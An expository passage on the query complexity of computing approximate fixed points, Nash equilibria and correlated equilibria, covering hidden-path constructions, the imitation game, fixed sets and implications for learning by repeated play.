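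In higher dimensions, the value of f at one point no longer shows on which side a fixed point lies. An algorithm can still find an ε-fixed point by trying every point of a grid with spacing 2ε/(λ + 1), because the grid point nearest to a fixed point is an ε-fixed point. For λ = 79 and ε = 1/88, this grid has 3,521^d points. In 1989, Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved that deterministic algorithms need a number of evaluations exponential in d, even when λ and ε are constants. They also showed that in two dimensions the number of evaluations must grow like a power of 1/ε, whereas in one dimension it grows only like log(1/ε).

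### A path that ends at the fixed point

The construction divides the cube into small cubes with edges of length 1/6. The central block, where every coordinate lies between 2/6 and 4/6, contains 2^d small cubes, one for each string of d bits. Two of these share a face if their strings differ in a single bit. A path starts at a known small cube, moves from neighbour to neighbour without visiting any small cube twice, and ends somewhere in the block.

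The map f pushes points along this path, which Rubinstein (2014) describes as a tube in *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games*. Outside the tube, f moves every point in the block in the same default direction, along an extra coordinate that the path does not use and the counts here ignore. Following f from any small cube off the path leads back to the start of the tube. On the tube's outer walls, f also moves points in the default direction, so a cube on the path looks the same from outside as any other cube. Inside the tube, f moves points towards the next cube. The fixed point lies in the last cube, which has no next cube.

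Three properties make this map useful:

- f is 79-Lipschitz.
- Outside the last cube, f moves every point by at least 1/88 in some coordinate.
- Within a small cube of the block, f depends only on whether the path passes through it and, if so, on the cubes just before and after.

Each evaluation therefore reveals very little. Evaluating a point off the path shows only that the path does not pass there, while evaluating a point on the path gives the previous cube and the next one. The algorithm can follow the path from the start, one cube at a time, or guess a cube further along. An algorithm has the same two options on the hill used to prove Hazan and Koren's bound.

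The 1989 proof applies only to deterministic algorithms. Babichenko (2014), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, extended it to randomised ones by drawing the path at random. A random walk takes 2^(d/3) steps through the bit strings, and the proof removes any loops. After d² steps, the walk's position is almost independent of its earlier one, and the walk is at any given string with probability at most 2 · 2^(−d).

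Suppose an algorithm makes 2^(d/3)/d⁴ evaluations. To simplify the analysis, the proof also reveals the next d⁴ steps of the walk after each evaluation. A guess then helps only if it hits a part of the path beyond the steps about to be revealed. The walk has at most 2^(d/3) later positions, so a single guess succeeds with probability at most 2 · 2^(−d) · 2^(d/3). The probability that at least one guess succeeds is at most 2 · 2^(−d/3)/d⁴. There is also a small chance that the walk contains a long loop, which would invalidate the argument. With that chance included, the algorithm finds the end of the path with probability at most 3 · 2^(−d/3). For d = 300, an algorithm that makes 1.6 × 10^20 evaluations succeeds with probability at most about 2 × 10^(−30).

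### Turning the map into a game with many players

Hart and Nisan had shown that deterministic algorithms need exponentially many payoff queries to find approximate Nash equilibria in games with n players, and they asked whether randomised algorithms do too. To answer this, Babichenko turned the map into a game, using an idea from a blog post by Eran Shmaya.

The game has two groups of d players. Each player picks a number from the grid 0, 1/k, 2/k, …, 1. Player i in group A picks a(i) and receives −(a(i) − b(i))², so she wants to match her counterpart in group B. Player i in group B picks b(i) and receives −(b(i) − f_i(a))², where f_i(a) is the i-th coordinate of f at the point a chosen by group A.

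If b(i) is random with mean m, the expected payoff of player i in group A is −(a(i) − m)² minus the variance of b(i), which she cannot influence. Apart from the variance, choosing the grid point nearest to m lowers her expected payoff by at most 1/(4k²), while choosing any grid point other than the two on either side of m lowers it by at least 1/k². In a well-supported equilibrium, every strategy in use is within ε of the best, so she uses only those two points if ε is below 3/(4k²). The same holds for group B. Let c be the point whose i-th coordinate lies midway between the two grid points that player i in group A may use. Adding up the rounding errors shows that f moves no coordinate of c by more than (λ + 3)/(2k). For λ = 79 and k = 3,608 this bound is exactly 1/88, so the end of the path can be found from c.

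Each payoff query in this game takes one evaluation of f, so the lower bound on evaluations also applies to payoff queries. For n = 2d players with 3,609 strategies each and ε = 5 × 10^(−8), a randomised algorithm needs about 2^(n/6) queries, up to a polynomial factor.

To handle games with two strategies per player, Babichenko replaces each original player with a line of nearly 3,700 players who point left or right along the grid. Together they choose the spot where two neighbours first point at each other. The bound is still 2^Ω(n), but the exponent is only about n/22,170. For d = 300, the game has 2.2 million players.

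### When small mistakes add up

An ordinary ε-Nash equilibrium is weaker than a well-supported one because it lets a player put a little probability on very bad strategies, so it could be much easier to find. With a million players, these small probabilities can add up to many simultaneous mistakes, and a map that depends on everyone's choice might then produce misleading incentives.

A standard way to repair an approximate Nash equilibrium is to move each player's probability from bad strategies to a good one. In an ε′-Nash equilibrium, each player can put probability up to about ε′/ε on strategies that are worse than a best response by ε. Moving that much probability for n players can change a payoff by nε′/ε. The repair therefore works only if ε′ is of order ε²/n, so Babichenko's bound for ordinary ε-Nash equilibria covers only errors of order 1/n.

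*Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Cheng and Tang, 2015) extended the bound to constant ε by replacing each player with a group of order log n players, so that individual mistakes cancel out. Outsiders react only to the group's majority choice, and each member receives what the original player would have received for that member's own choice. Suppose each player has two strategies, one worse than the other by at least 4ε. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, each group member plays the worse strategy with probability at most 1/4. By Hoeffding's inequality, the worse strategy wins the majority in a group of size s with probability at most exp(−s/8). If s = 8⌈ln(n/ε)⌉, this is at most ε/n, so these probabilities add up to at most ε over all n groups. Setting them to zero turns the groups' majority choices into an 8ε-well-supported equilibrium of the original game.

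Answering a query on the new game takes at most 2n queries on the old one, so the number of queries stays exponential in the original number of players. But the new game has more players. For 1,000 original players and ε = 10^(−8), each group needs 208 members. In terms of the new number of players N, the bound is 2^Ω(N/log N), and Chen, Cheng and Tang left open whether the logarithm could be removed.

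Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, removed it and proved a stronger result. His lower bound of 2^Ω(n) queries holds even if a constant fraction δ of the players can play arbitrarily badly, as long as everyone else is within ε of a best response. Querying every profile takes 2^n queries, so the exponent is optimal up to a constant factor.

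The original path cannot give such a result. Each of its steps changes one bit, so f may move a point noticeably in only one coordinate. If the players responsible for that coordinate are allowed to play badly, almost any point on the path looks like a fixed point. Rubinstein instead uses an error-correcting code to assign each vertex of an abstract path a longer bit string, so that any two strings differ in a constant fraction of their positions. The hidden path now runs along straight lines between these strings, and f moves points noticeably in a constant fraction of the coordinates.

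Evaluating f at a point must still reveal only the nearby part of the path. Rubinstein therefore divides the coordinates into a block for the current vertex, one for the next vertex, and one that marks whether the next vertex is being computed or copied. Only one block changes along each line. Near the line, the other two blocks are close to valid strings and determine which line it is. If a point is too far from any valid string to decode, f moves it in the default direction.

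### Two players who imitate each other

The games so far have many players with few strategies each. Letting one player choose a whole point of the cube gives a game with two players and very many strategies. If both players instead chose vertices of the path, the game would have an approximate equilibrium that contains no information about where the path ends. Suppose one player gets 1 for naming the vertex after the other's, the other gets 1 for matching, and the last vertex counts as its own successor. The only pure equilibrium is at the end of the path. But if the path visits V vertices and both players choose uniformly among them, neither can gain more than 1/V by changing strategy, as Babichenko points out in a survey. With 2^100 vertices, this equilibrium is almost exact.

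The imitation game avoids this problem because payoffs depend on distance. The row player chooses x and the column player chooses y, both in [0,1]^d, and the payoffs are

u₁(x, y) = −‖x − y‖² and u₂(x, y) = −‖y − f(x)‖².

Here ‖z‖² is the average of the squares of z's coordinates, so payoffs lie between −1 and 0. Suppose the column player draws y at random with mean ȳ. For any x,

E‖x − y‖² = ‖x − ȳ‖² + E‖y − ȳ‖².

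The last term does not depend on x, so the row player has exactly one best response, x = ȳ. By the same calculation, the column player's only best response to a random x is the average of f(x). In an equilibrium, players give positive probability only to best responses, and each player has only one. Every equilibrium is therefore pure. It satisfies x = y and y = f(x), so x = f(x). Conversely, every fixed point gives an equilibrium in which both players choose it. (A correlated equilibrium of this game gives only a looser object, which Anagnostides and colleagues call a fixed set.)

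The one-dimensional map f(x) = 1 − x² is again the example. If the column player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, the row player does best with 0.5, which earns −0.25, while 0 or 1 would earn −0.5. If the row player chooses 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, f(x) is 0.96 or 0.36, and the column player's best response is their average, 0.66. In both cases, once the other player responds, the player who mixed does better by switching to a single number. In the only equilibrium, both players choose 0.618.

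### Rounding to a grid

A finite game needs finitely many strategies, so let each coordinate be a multiple of 1/k. Each player then has N = (k + 1)^d pure strategies, and naming one takes n = d · log₂(k + 1) bits.

On a grid, equilibria need not be pure. With k = 4, the example has the strategies 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The column player's best response to 0.5 is 0.75, and her best response to 0.75 is 0.5, the grid point nearest to 0.4375. Since the row player always copies her, their best responses cycle. In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, the row player chooses 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0.75 with probability 0.4, and the column player chooses each with probability 1/2. The average of f(x) is then 0.625, halfway between 0.5 and 0.75, so the column player is indifferent between them. Her own average choice is also 0.625, so the row player is indifferent too. This average is almost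 a fixed point, since f(0.625) is about 0.609.

The same holds in every dimension and for approximate equilibria. Suppose the players are in an ε-Nash equilibrium of the rounded game. Some grid point lies within 1/(2k) of ȳ in every coordinate, so the row player can get within 1/(4k²) of her best payoff on the full cube. If η² = ε + 1/(4k²), then

- E‖x − ȳ‖² ≤ η², because the row player is within ε of her best grid point;
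- ‖ȳ − E f(x)‖ ≤ η, by the same argument for the column player.

If f is L-Lipschitz in this norm, the average of f(x) is within Lη of f(ȳ). Adding the two distances gives

‖ȳ − f(ȳ)‖ ≤ (1 + L)η.

So ȳ is an approximate fixed point, and an algorithm that finds the equilibrium can compute it without further queries.

For Rubinstein's coded maps, L and the required accuracy are constants, so k and ε can be fixed at values that make (1 + L)η small enough to reveal the end of the path. Anagnostides and colleagues state that a randomised algorithm needs 2^Ω(d) evaluations of f to find the fixed point. Each payoff query takes one evaluation of f, so solving the imitation game for a constant ε needs 2^Ω(d) payoff queries. Because k is constant, d is proportional to n, and the number of queries is exponential in the length of a strategy's name.

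The original path gives explicit numbers if ε may shrink as d grows. A single coordinate can differ by up to √d times the distance in this norm, so the largest coordinate of ȳ − f(ȳ) is at most 80√d · η. This bound is below 1/88 if ε = 10^(−8)/d and k is at least 5,000√d. For d = 300, a strategy's name has about 4,900 bits, ε is about 3 × 10^(−11), and the algorithm needs more than 10^20 queries.

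### What the imitation game adds

For payoff queries alone, 2^Ω(d) is a weak bound because it is a small power of N, whereas hiding one good row forces order N queries. But the imitation game remains hard for an algorithm with a stronger oracle, which can solve the hidden-row game easily.

Consider payoff-vector queries. If the algorithm lists s points x with their probabilities, the column player's payoffs for all N strategies depend only on f at those s points. Her best response is the average of these values, rounded to the grid. The row player's payoffs do not involve f at all. An algorithm that makes q queries, each with a list of at most s strategies, therefore learns at most qs values of f, so

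qs ≥ 2^Ω(d).

In zero-sum games, by contrast, multiplicative weights finds an ε-approximate equilibrium for constant ε with only order n queries, each on a random sample of order n strategies. So with vector queries on short lists, finding an approximate equilibrium takes polynomially many queries in zero-sum games and exponentially many in general games.

Averaging f over more points does not help if the answers contain a small error. In Babichenko's version of the fixed-point problem, the algorithm can query the average of f over any probability distribution and receives an answer correct to within δ. With high probability, an average over a random sample of order d/δ² points is accurate enough to answer such a query. Finding the end of the path therefore takes δ² · 2^Ω(d) of these queries, which is still exponential in d if δ is exponentially small with a small enough exponent. An algorithm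 could learn the map in a few queries only if the answers had an enormous number of correct digits, as in the trick for reading a whole payoff matrix from one vector.

The same sampling argument applies to expected-payoff queries in games with n players. The number of queries needed is still exponential if the answers have an error of δ.

### How large ε can be

These bounds hold for constant ε, but Babichenko wrote in 2019 that the proofs gave values of only around 10^(−6), and often much smaller, because they did not optimise ε. The bounds therefore do not rule out quickly finding an equilibrium that could satisfy a player who does not care about a millionth of the payoff range. For general two-player games, a randomised algorithm needs only order N log N payoff queries when ε is slightly above 0.382. The number of queries needed may rise to nearly N² at some ε between 10^(−6) and 0.382,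 but the survey lists finding that value as an open problem.

There is a similar gap for games with n players and two strategies each. The lower bounds have the form (1 + c)^n for a very small constant c, and when the survey was written, no known algorithm improved on 2^n for small constant ε. Making ε larger could therefore help, but there is no proof that it helps much at, say, ε = 0.1.

### When no player has much influence

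In many large games, one person's choice hardly affects anyone else. A game is λ-Lipschitz if a change of strategy by one player changes any other player's payoff by at most λ. Azrieli and Shmaya showed in 2013 that such games have approximate equilibria in pure strategies. According to Goldberg and Katzman (2021), in *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games*, an ε-approximate one exists for n players with m strategies each whenever

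ε ≥ λ · √(8n · log(2mn)).

The proof draws one pure strategy for each player from a mixed equilibrium. Because no player has much influence on the others' payoffs, every player's payoffs are likely to stay close to their averages. With 10,000 players, two strategies each and λ = 1/10,000, an approximate pure equilibrium exists with an error of about 0.1. Checking a proposed one takes only mn queries.

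Finding a pure approximate equilibrium can still be hard. Goldberg and Katzman prove that randomised algorithms need a number of queries exponential in nλ/ε, for games with two strategies per player and ε below a small constant. They start from one of Babichenko's hard games and replace every player with a population of L players. Each member plays against the average behaviour of the other populations, so each player's influence shrinks by a factor of L. When everyone in the large game plays a pure strategy, the share of a population playing each strategy gives a mixed strategy for the original player. A pure approximate equilibrium of the large game thus gives a well-supported equilibrium of the small one. Payoffs in the large game are expected payoffs in the small one, so the proof needs the version of Babichenko's bound that allows queries about distributions.

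The new game has n players, L times as many as the original, but only the original number appears in the exponent. Before any rescaling of payoffs, λ is 1/L, so the original game has nλ players. Multiplying all payoffs by a constant changes λ and ε by the same factor, so the bound depends on their ratio.

At the largest λ for which the theorem of Azrieli and Shmaya guarantees a pure equilibrium, nλ/ε is of order √(n/log n), so the lower bound is still exponential in roughly the square root of the number of players. When λ = 1/n, however, nλ/ε is 1/ε, and the lower bound does not grow with n. For games with this λ and two strategies per player, *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* credits Goldberg and co-authors with a randomised algorithm that finds 1/8-approximate Nash equilibria, possibly mixed, using logarithmically many queries. The result is from *Logarithmic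 Query Complexity for Approximate Nash Computation in Large Games* (2016). For an unlimited number of strategies per player, the same group guarantees an error just above 3/4.

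## Correlated equilibria: easy with many players, hard with many strategies

The conditions that define a correlated equilibrium are linear inequalities in the probabilities of the strategy profiles, so if the payoff table is small enough to read, a linear program finds a correlated equilibrium quickly without computing a fixed point. If the table is exponentially large, the number of queries needed depends on whether the table is large because the game has many players or because it has many strategies.

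### Many players with two strategies each

Hart and Nisan count payoff queries for n players with two strategies each, and distinguish four cases. Babichenko and Barman (2013), in *Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibrium*, settled one of them, finding exact equilibria with a deterministic algorithm.

| | Randomised algorithm | Deterministic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| ε-correlated equilibrium, for a small constant ε | O(n log n) | 2^Ω(n) |
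| Exact correlated equilibrium | 2^Ω(n) | 2^Ω(n) |

The algorithm for the easy case simulates repeated play. The players follow a randomised low-regret rule for 16 ln(4n)/ε² rounds, and with probability at least 1/2 the list of profiles played is an approximate correlated equilibrium. The algorithm tracks every player's regret during play, so it can check the list without further queries and start again if the check fails. On average it makes at most 64n ln(4n)/ε² queries. For 300 players and ε = 0.1, that is about 14 million queries in a game with 2 × 10^90 profiles, and the output lists about 11,000 of them.

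Linear programs of this form can require many queries. Suppose an algorithm must choose N nonnegative numbers x(j) that add up to 1 and satisfy Σ a(j)x(j) ≥ 0, where one hidden coefficient a(k) is 1 and all the others are −3. Even if the weighted sum only has to be at least −1/2, x(k) must be at least 5/8, so the algorithm must find k, which takes order N queries. The program for correlated equilibria has 2^n unknowns and more structure. Hart and Nisan list as an open problem why this structure helps in only one of the four cases.

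### An adversary on the hypercube

For deterministic algorithms, the exponential bound holds even at ε = 1/2. Each profile can be represented as a corner of the n-dimensional hypercube, with edges joining profiles that differ in one player's choice. In the hard games, the player whose choice differs gets a payoff of 1 at one end of the edge and 0 at the other, and an arrow along the edge points to the end with 1.

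Consider the rule "always do the opposite of what the mediator recommends". At a profile with a arrows pointing in and n − a pointing out, the players' gains from this rule add up to n − 2a. In a 1/2-correlated equilibrium each player gains at most 1/2 on average, so the total is at most n/2 on average. At least one recommended profile must therefore have n − 2a ≤ n/2, which means that at least n/4 arrows point into it. (With two strategies, the gain from this rule is the sum of the gains from the two constant rules, so the argument also covers coarse correlated equilibria if ε ≤ 1/4.)

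An adversary can stop the algorithm from finding such a profile. Whenever the algorithm queries a corner, the adversary makes every undecided arrow there point outwards. If the algorithm first queried all the neighbours of some corner, every arrow at that corner would point into it. To prevent this, the adversary decides a corner's arrows in advance as soon as it has decided more than n/8 of the corner's neighbours.

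Each advance decision might force others, but a theorem about the hypercube limits how many can follow. It states that any U corners have at most (U log₂ U)/2 edges among them. Each corner decided in advance adds at least n/8 edges. If q queries led to q such corners, there would be at least qn/8 edges among 2q corners. By the theorem, there can be at most q log₂(2q), so q would have to be at least 2^(n/8 − 1). With fewer queries, the adversary can always order its decisions so that fewer than n/4 arrows point into any corner. For n = 300, this gives a bound of about 10^11 queries, including those needed to inspect the profiles in the output.

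The adversary adapts the game to the queries, so the argument doesn't extend to randomised algorithms. A deterministic algorithm also can't avoid the bound by outputting a short formula for a distribution over exponentially many profiles, because Hart and Nisan convert any such algorithm into one that lists few profiles, which raises the error from ε to order √ε.

### Exact equilibria

Even randomised algorithms need exponentially many queries to find an exact equilibrium. For deterministic algorithms, Babichenko and Barman prove a lower bound of 2^n/(n² + 1) queries, or about 2 × 10^85 for 300 players. Their adversary sets the players' total gain from switching to 1 at every queried profile, so no distribution over these profiles can be an equilibrium. What a player gains by switching, she loses by switching back, so the totals over all 2^n profiles must add up to zero. The adversary can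 therefore set the total to 1 at every profile except one, which gets −(2^n − 1), and it chooses for this an unqueried profile to which the output gives almost no probability. If the output instead puts high probability on profiles whose payoffs are not yet fixed, the adversary gives one player a strong incentive to deviate there.

For randomised algorithms, Hart and Nisan use a path that first visits every profile and then continues at random for n · 2^(n/3) steps. The player who moves at step j gains j by moving forward. At a profile between steps j and j + 1, one player would gain j + 1 by moving on and another would lose j by moving back, so each visit adds 1 to the total gain. Every profile except the last therefore has a positive total gain. Since the average total gain in an exact equilibrium can't be positive, the equilibrium must include the last profile. Finding that profile takes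 about 2^(n/3)/n queries, for the same reasons as with the hidden paths in the previous section.

This theorem has two conditions that the deterministic bound at ε = 1/2 doesn't need. First, the payoffs grow to about 2^n, so each takes order n bits to write. After rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, the decisive differences between payoffs are exponentially small, so the bound covers only exact equilibria and exponentially small ε. It is open whether exact equilibria remain hard to find if all payoffs are 0 or 1. Second, the theorem counts the profiles in the output's support as well as the queries, because an algorithm could otherwise include the last profile without finding it, by spreading its output over the whole cube. Hart and Nisan can drop this second condition only for randomised algorithms that never make a mistake.

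### The ellipsoid method

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's method, which Jiang and Leyton-Brown refined, finds exact correlated equilibria deterministically and in polynomial time when there are many players with few strategies each. The method queries mixed profiles, so this doesn't contradict the table.

The method starts from the dual of the linear program. For each player i and each pair of strategies a and b, the dual has a weight y_i(a, b) ≥ 0 on the player's gain from playing b when told to play a. If some choice of weights made the weighted sum of gains positive at every profile, no correlated equilibrium could exist. One always exists, so no such weights do, but the algorithm searches for them anyway, which is why the method goes by the name "ellipsoid against hope". The search proceeds as follows:

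1. Keep an ellipsoid that would have to contain any solution, and take the weights at its centre.
2. For each player, treat y_i(a, b) as the rate at which she moves from a to b, and find a mixed strategy that these moves leave unchanged. If all players mix independently in this way, the weighted gains average exactly zero, so the centre is not a solution.
3. Use the expected payoffs at this mixed profile to cut away part of the ellipsoid, and repeat with a smaller one.

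Once the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution, a suitable mixture of the mixed profiles from step 2 is a correlated equilibrium.

Step 3 needs expected payoffs, each of which can take exponentially many payoff queries to compute. Jiang and Leyton-Brown replace each mixed profile with a single pure one, but they still use expected payoffs to find it. Babichenko and Barman show that an algorithm limited to payoff queries can't find an exact correlated equilibrium unless it can also find a suitable pure profile for given weights.

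The method also needs few strategies per player, because the dual has n · m(m − 1) weights for n players with m strategies each. That is 600 weights for 300 players with two strategies each, but about 2^201 for two players with 2^100 strategies each. With that many weights, the method would be impractical even if an oracle returned expected payoffs instantly.

### Fixed sets

With two players and N strategies each, the game with one good row requires order N payoff queries, even to find a coarse correlated equilibrium, but its payoffs have no pattern that an algorithm could exploit. In the imitation game, where the row player tries to match y and the column player tries to match f(x), payoffs change smoothly and the best response to any mixture is an average. An algorithm can work out f(x) from d + 1 payoff queries. Low-regret play then finds a coarse correlated equilibrium with a number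 of queries polynomial in d and 1/ε, but correlated equilibria are much harder to find.

Suppose a mediator draws a pair (x, y) and tells each player their own part. A row player who hears x does best by playing the average of y given x, and switching to this average gains her the squared distance between it and x. In an exact correlated equilibrium, x must therefore equal the average of y given x. Likewise, y must equal the average of f(x) given y. Each recommended x is thus an average of points y, and each y is an average of values of f at recommended points. If S is the set of recommended points x, then

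S ⊆ conv f(S),

where conv f(S), the convex hull, contains every weighted average of the points in f(S). Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, call a nonempty finite set with this property a fixed set of f.

A fixed set with one point is a fixed point. The points of a cycle also form a fixed set, such as {0, 1} for f(x) = 1 − x², which maps 0 to 1 and 1 to 0. Other fixed sets are neither fixed points nor cycles. Let f(x) = 4x − 3/2, cut off at 0 and 1, so that f(3/8) = 0 and f(5/8) = 1. The mediator recommends x = 3/8 or 5/8 to the row player with equal probability. She then recommends y = 1/4 or 3/4 to the column player, on the same side of 1/2 as x with probability 3/4. A row player who hears 5/8 expects y to average 3/4 · 3/4 + 1/4 · 1/4 = 5/8. A column player who hears 3/4 expects f(x) to be 1 with probability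 3/4 and 0 otherwise, which averages 3/4. By symmetry, the other two recommendations are also optimal. This is an exact correlated equilibrium, but f moves both recommended values of x by 3/8.

In the approximate version, each point x_i of S has weights P(i, j) on the points x_j. A random walk on S moves from x_i to x_j with probability P(i, j). S is an ε-fixed set if the distance between x_i and Σ P(i, j)f(x_j) is at most ε on average over a long walk. An ε-correlated equilibrium of the imitation game gives a 2√ε-fixed set.

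### Slowing the map down

To turn this into a lower bound, one has to recover a fixed point from a fixed set. For cycles, it is enough to replace f with a slower map

f_α(x) = (1 − α)x + αf(x),

which has the same fixed points but moves only a fraction α of the way to f(x). For f(x) = 1 − x² and α = 1/2, repeated application from 0 no longer alternates between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5, 0.625, 0.617 and 0.618, which is the fixed point to three decimal places.

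In higher dimensions a slowed map can still have cycles, but the points of a short cycle are approximate fixed points. Distances in the cube are at most 1 in the norm of the imitation game, so f_α moves each point by at most α, and all points of a cycle of length k lie within kα of each other. The moves around the cycle sum to zero, so the average of f(x) − x over its points is also zero. If f is L-Lipschitz, f(x) − x differs by at most (L + 1)kα between any two of these points, so its norm is at most (L + 1)kα at each of them. With L = 2, k = 100 and α = 1/30,000, every point of the cycle is a 0.01-fixed point. Since evaluating f_α takes one evaluation of f, finding a short cycle of the slowed map is as hard as finding an approximate fixed point.

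A general fixed set can remain a fixed set no matter how much the map is slowed. For the steep map above, f_α(5/8) = 5/8 + 3α/8 and f_α(3/8) = 3/8 − 3α/8. Both 3/8 and 5/8 lie between these values, so {3/8, 5/8} is a fixed set of f_α for every α, even though neither point is near a fixed point.

The weights, however, depend on α. At α = 1, each of the two points is an average of two values of f, with weight 5/8 on one and 3/8 on the other. Suppose a pair of points satisfies the condition at α = 0.1 with these same weights. The slowed map stretches distances by a factor of at most 1.3, and the averaging shrinks the gap between the two values to a quarter of its size. The distance between the points is then at most 0.325 times itself, so it must be zero, and the points coincide at a fixed point of f.

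Anagnostides and colleagues therefore combine r copies of the cube and slow f by a different amount in each:

g(x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ʳ⁾) = (f_α₁(x⁽¹⁾), …, f_αᵣ(x⁽ʳ⁾)).

A fixed set of g contains a fixed set of each slowed map, all with the same weights. If the same weights worked for every α, the limit as α goes to zero would give a fixed point. In the limit f_α becomes the identity, so each point of the set is a weighted average of the others. If a point lies furthest in some direction, the points it averages must lie equally far out, and following the weights from point to point shows that all the points coincide. For each α the moves also cancel on average over a long walk, so f leaves the common point unchanged.

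With finitely many copies, the proof uses entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict where the random walk will be. For a set of k points, the entropy lies between 0 and ln k and never decreases as the walk gets longer. Among r + 1 increasing lengths, there must therefore be two consecutive ones between which the entropy grows by at most (ln k)/r. The steps in the matching copy are so small that the shorter walk stays near its start, and because the entropy grows so little, the longer walk can't be much more spread out. If the points moved substantially on average, the longer walk would carry them out of the cube. The points that the walk is likely to reach therefore lie close together and hardly move on average, so at least one of them is an approximate fixed point. The number of copies only needs to grow in proportion to log k. The idea of using several values of α came from OpenAI's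 model GPT-6 Astra. Until then, Anagnostides and colleagues had a hardness proof only for fixed sets of constant size in low dimensions.

### The bound for two players

For every constant C ≥ 1 there is a constant c > 0 such that any randomised algorithm that computes, with probability at least 2/3, a d^(−c)-correlated equilibrium supported on at most d^C profiles needs

2^Ω(d/log d)

payoff queries in the worst case. This holds even for two players who each choose a point in [0,1]^d and whose payoffs are concave and quadratic in their own choice.

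The logarithm in the bound comes from the copies. Rubinstein's maps on a d₀-dimensional cube require 2^Ω(d₀) evaluations. The new game uses order log d₀ copies, so d is of order d₀ log d₀, and each payoff query takes order log d₀ evaluations of the original map. As with Nash equilibria, the bound also covers payoff-vector queries on short lists of strategies.

The strategies are points in a cube, so there are infinitely many, but the rounding argument from the previous section still works. Rounding to a grid with spacing d^(−c/2) adds only order d^(−c) to the error. Each strategy can then be named with n bits, where n is of order d log d. The bound becomes 2^Ω(n/log² n), which grows faster than any polynomial in n.

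### Precision and support size

The limit on the support is chosen first, and the error must then be small enough for that limit, because otherwise an approximate fixed set is easy to find. Applying f repeatedly from any starting point x₁ gives M points x₁, x₂ = f(x₁), and so on. Each point after the first is exactly the image of the one before. If we pair the first point with the image of the last, the error there is at most 1 and counts for 1/M of the average, so the list is a 1/M-fixed set. For ε = 0.01, the list has 100 points and takes 99 evaluations in any dimension.

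Any lower bound based on fixed sets must therefore restrict the output to a list too short for this method. The proof requires an error smaller than a fixed power of 1/K, where K is the largest support allowed. The theorem rules out algorithms whose query count and output size are polynomial in d and log(1/ε), as linear programming achieves for small payoff tables. It doesn't rule out algorithms that are polynomial in d and 1/ε, because at error d^(−c) they could list more than d^C profiles.

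The repeated-application method doesn't itself give such an algorithm for correlated equilibria, because a fixed set need not come from a correlated equilibrium. Suppose f(x) = 1 − x² and the mediator recommends only x = 0 and x = 1. A row player who hears 0 must expect y to be 0 on average, so y must always be 0 when x is 0. Similarly, y must always be 1 when x is 1. A column player who hears 0 then knows that x is 0 and would do better by playing f(0) = 1.

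### When the algorithm can read the game

A query bound does not apply if the algorithm has a program for f. In that case, the same constructions show that the problems are PPAD-hard under the conditions in the table, where ℓ is the length of the game's description and C is any constant of at least 1.

| Problem | Error | Largest support | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of a Lipschitz map on [0,1]^d | d^(−c) | d^C points | none |
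| Correlated equilibrium, two players, payoffs quadratic in a player's own strategy | d^(−c) | d^C profiles | none |
| Correlated equilibrium, constant number of players, payoffs linear in each player's strategy | exponentially small in a power of ℓ | ℓ^C profiles | none |
| The same | ℓ^(−c) | ℓ^C profiles | the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, for which OpenAI recently announced a proof |

In the last two rows, each player chooses a point in a polytope defined by linear inequalities. Linear payoffs can't contain the squared distances of the imitation game, so Anagnostides and colleagues encode the squares in the strategy sets. Each coordinate x gets an extra coordinate t that lowers the player's payoff, and the inequalities force t to be at least a piecewise-linear approximation of x². With ten auxiliary variables, the approximation has 1,024 pieces and an error below 1/4,000,000.

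Finding a correlated equilibrium is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. Within the limits in the table, it is no easier either. The limit on the support is less restrictive than it looks, because a polynomial-time algorithm can list only polynomially many profiles. For fixed sets, the hardness also extends to much larger supports if the algorithm outputs a fast sampling procedure instead of a list. In that case, the error must shrink as the support grows, and the reduction is randomised.

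### Extensive-form games

The table doesn't cover extensive-form games, whose strategy sets are a special kind of polytope. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that learning by repeated play takes exponentially many rounds in these games, but they leave open whether another method could compute a correlated equilibrium quickly.

Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) narrowed the question in November with *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*. In their setting, the mediator gives each player a complete plan before play begins, and players never forget what they knew or did. They prove that finding an exact correlated equilibrium is in PPAD for any number of players. Their algorithm first finds a Nash equilibrium with an exponentially small error, which is a PPAD problem. It then reduces this equilibrium to a short list of profiles without changing any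 player's gain from deviating. The list has at most 1 + L(L − 1) profiles for a game tree with L leaves. If the error is small enough, some probabilities on these profiles give an exact correlated equilibrium, and a linear program finds them.

For two players, the problem is also PPAD-hard if the equilibrium's support may not exceed a limit roughly quadratic in the size of the tree. The proof starts from an ordinary r × r game whose Nash equilibrium is hard to find. A coin toss decides whether the players play this game or a matching game, in which each names one of m labels, and one player wins if the labels match and the other if they differ. In an exact correlated equilibrium, neither player's recommendation may give any information about the other's label, which already requires m² profiles. For r = 10, the construction uses m = 8,192 and a tree of 49,259 nodes. The limit is 8,201² profiles,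 only 0.2% more than m². With so few extra profiles, the players' moves in the 10 × 10 game must be nearly independent, so they form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

These games are hard only because of the limit. A linear program quickly finds a correlated equilibrium of the 10 × 10 game, and combining it with independent random labels gives an exact equilibrium of the whole game with at most 100m² profiles. So a proof of hardness without the limit would need different games. For extensive-form games in general, nobody has found such a proof or a polynomial-time algorithm that computes an exact correlated equilibrium.

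## What the bounds mean for players who learn by repeated play

Game theorists often justify equilibrium as the result of learning, in which people who play the same game repeatedly adjust their strategies until nobody wants to switch. But this learning process is also a way of computing an equilibrium, so lower bounds on algorithms limit how fast the learners can reach one.

### From queries to rounds

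Suppose that working out every player's next mixed strategy takes at most q payoff queries on top of those from earlier rounds. An algorithm can then play all the parts itself. If the players reach an equilibrium within T rounds, the algorithm finds it with at most qT queries. So if some game requires Q queries,

T ≥ Q/q.

The algorithm knows the whole history of play, so this holds whether the equilibrium consists of the players' current strategies or of their averages.

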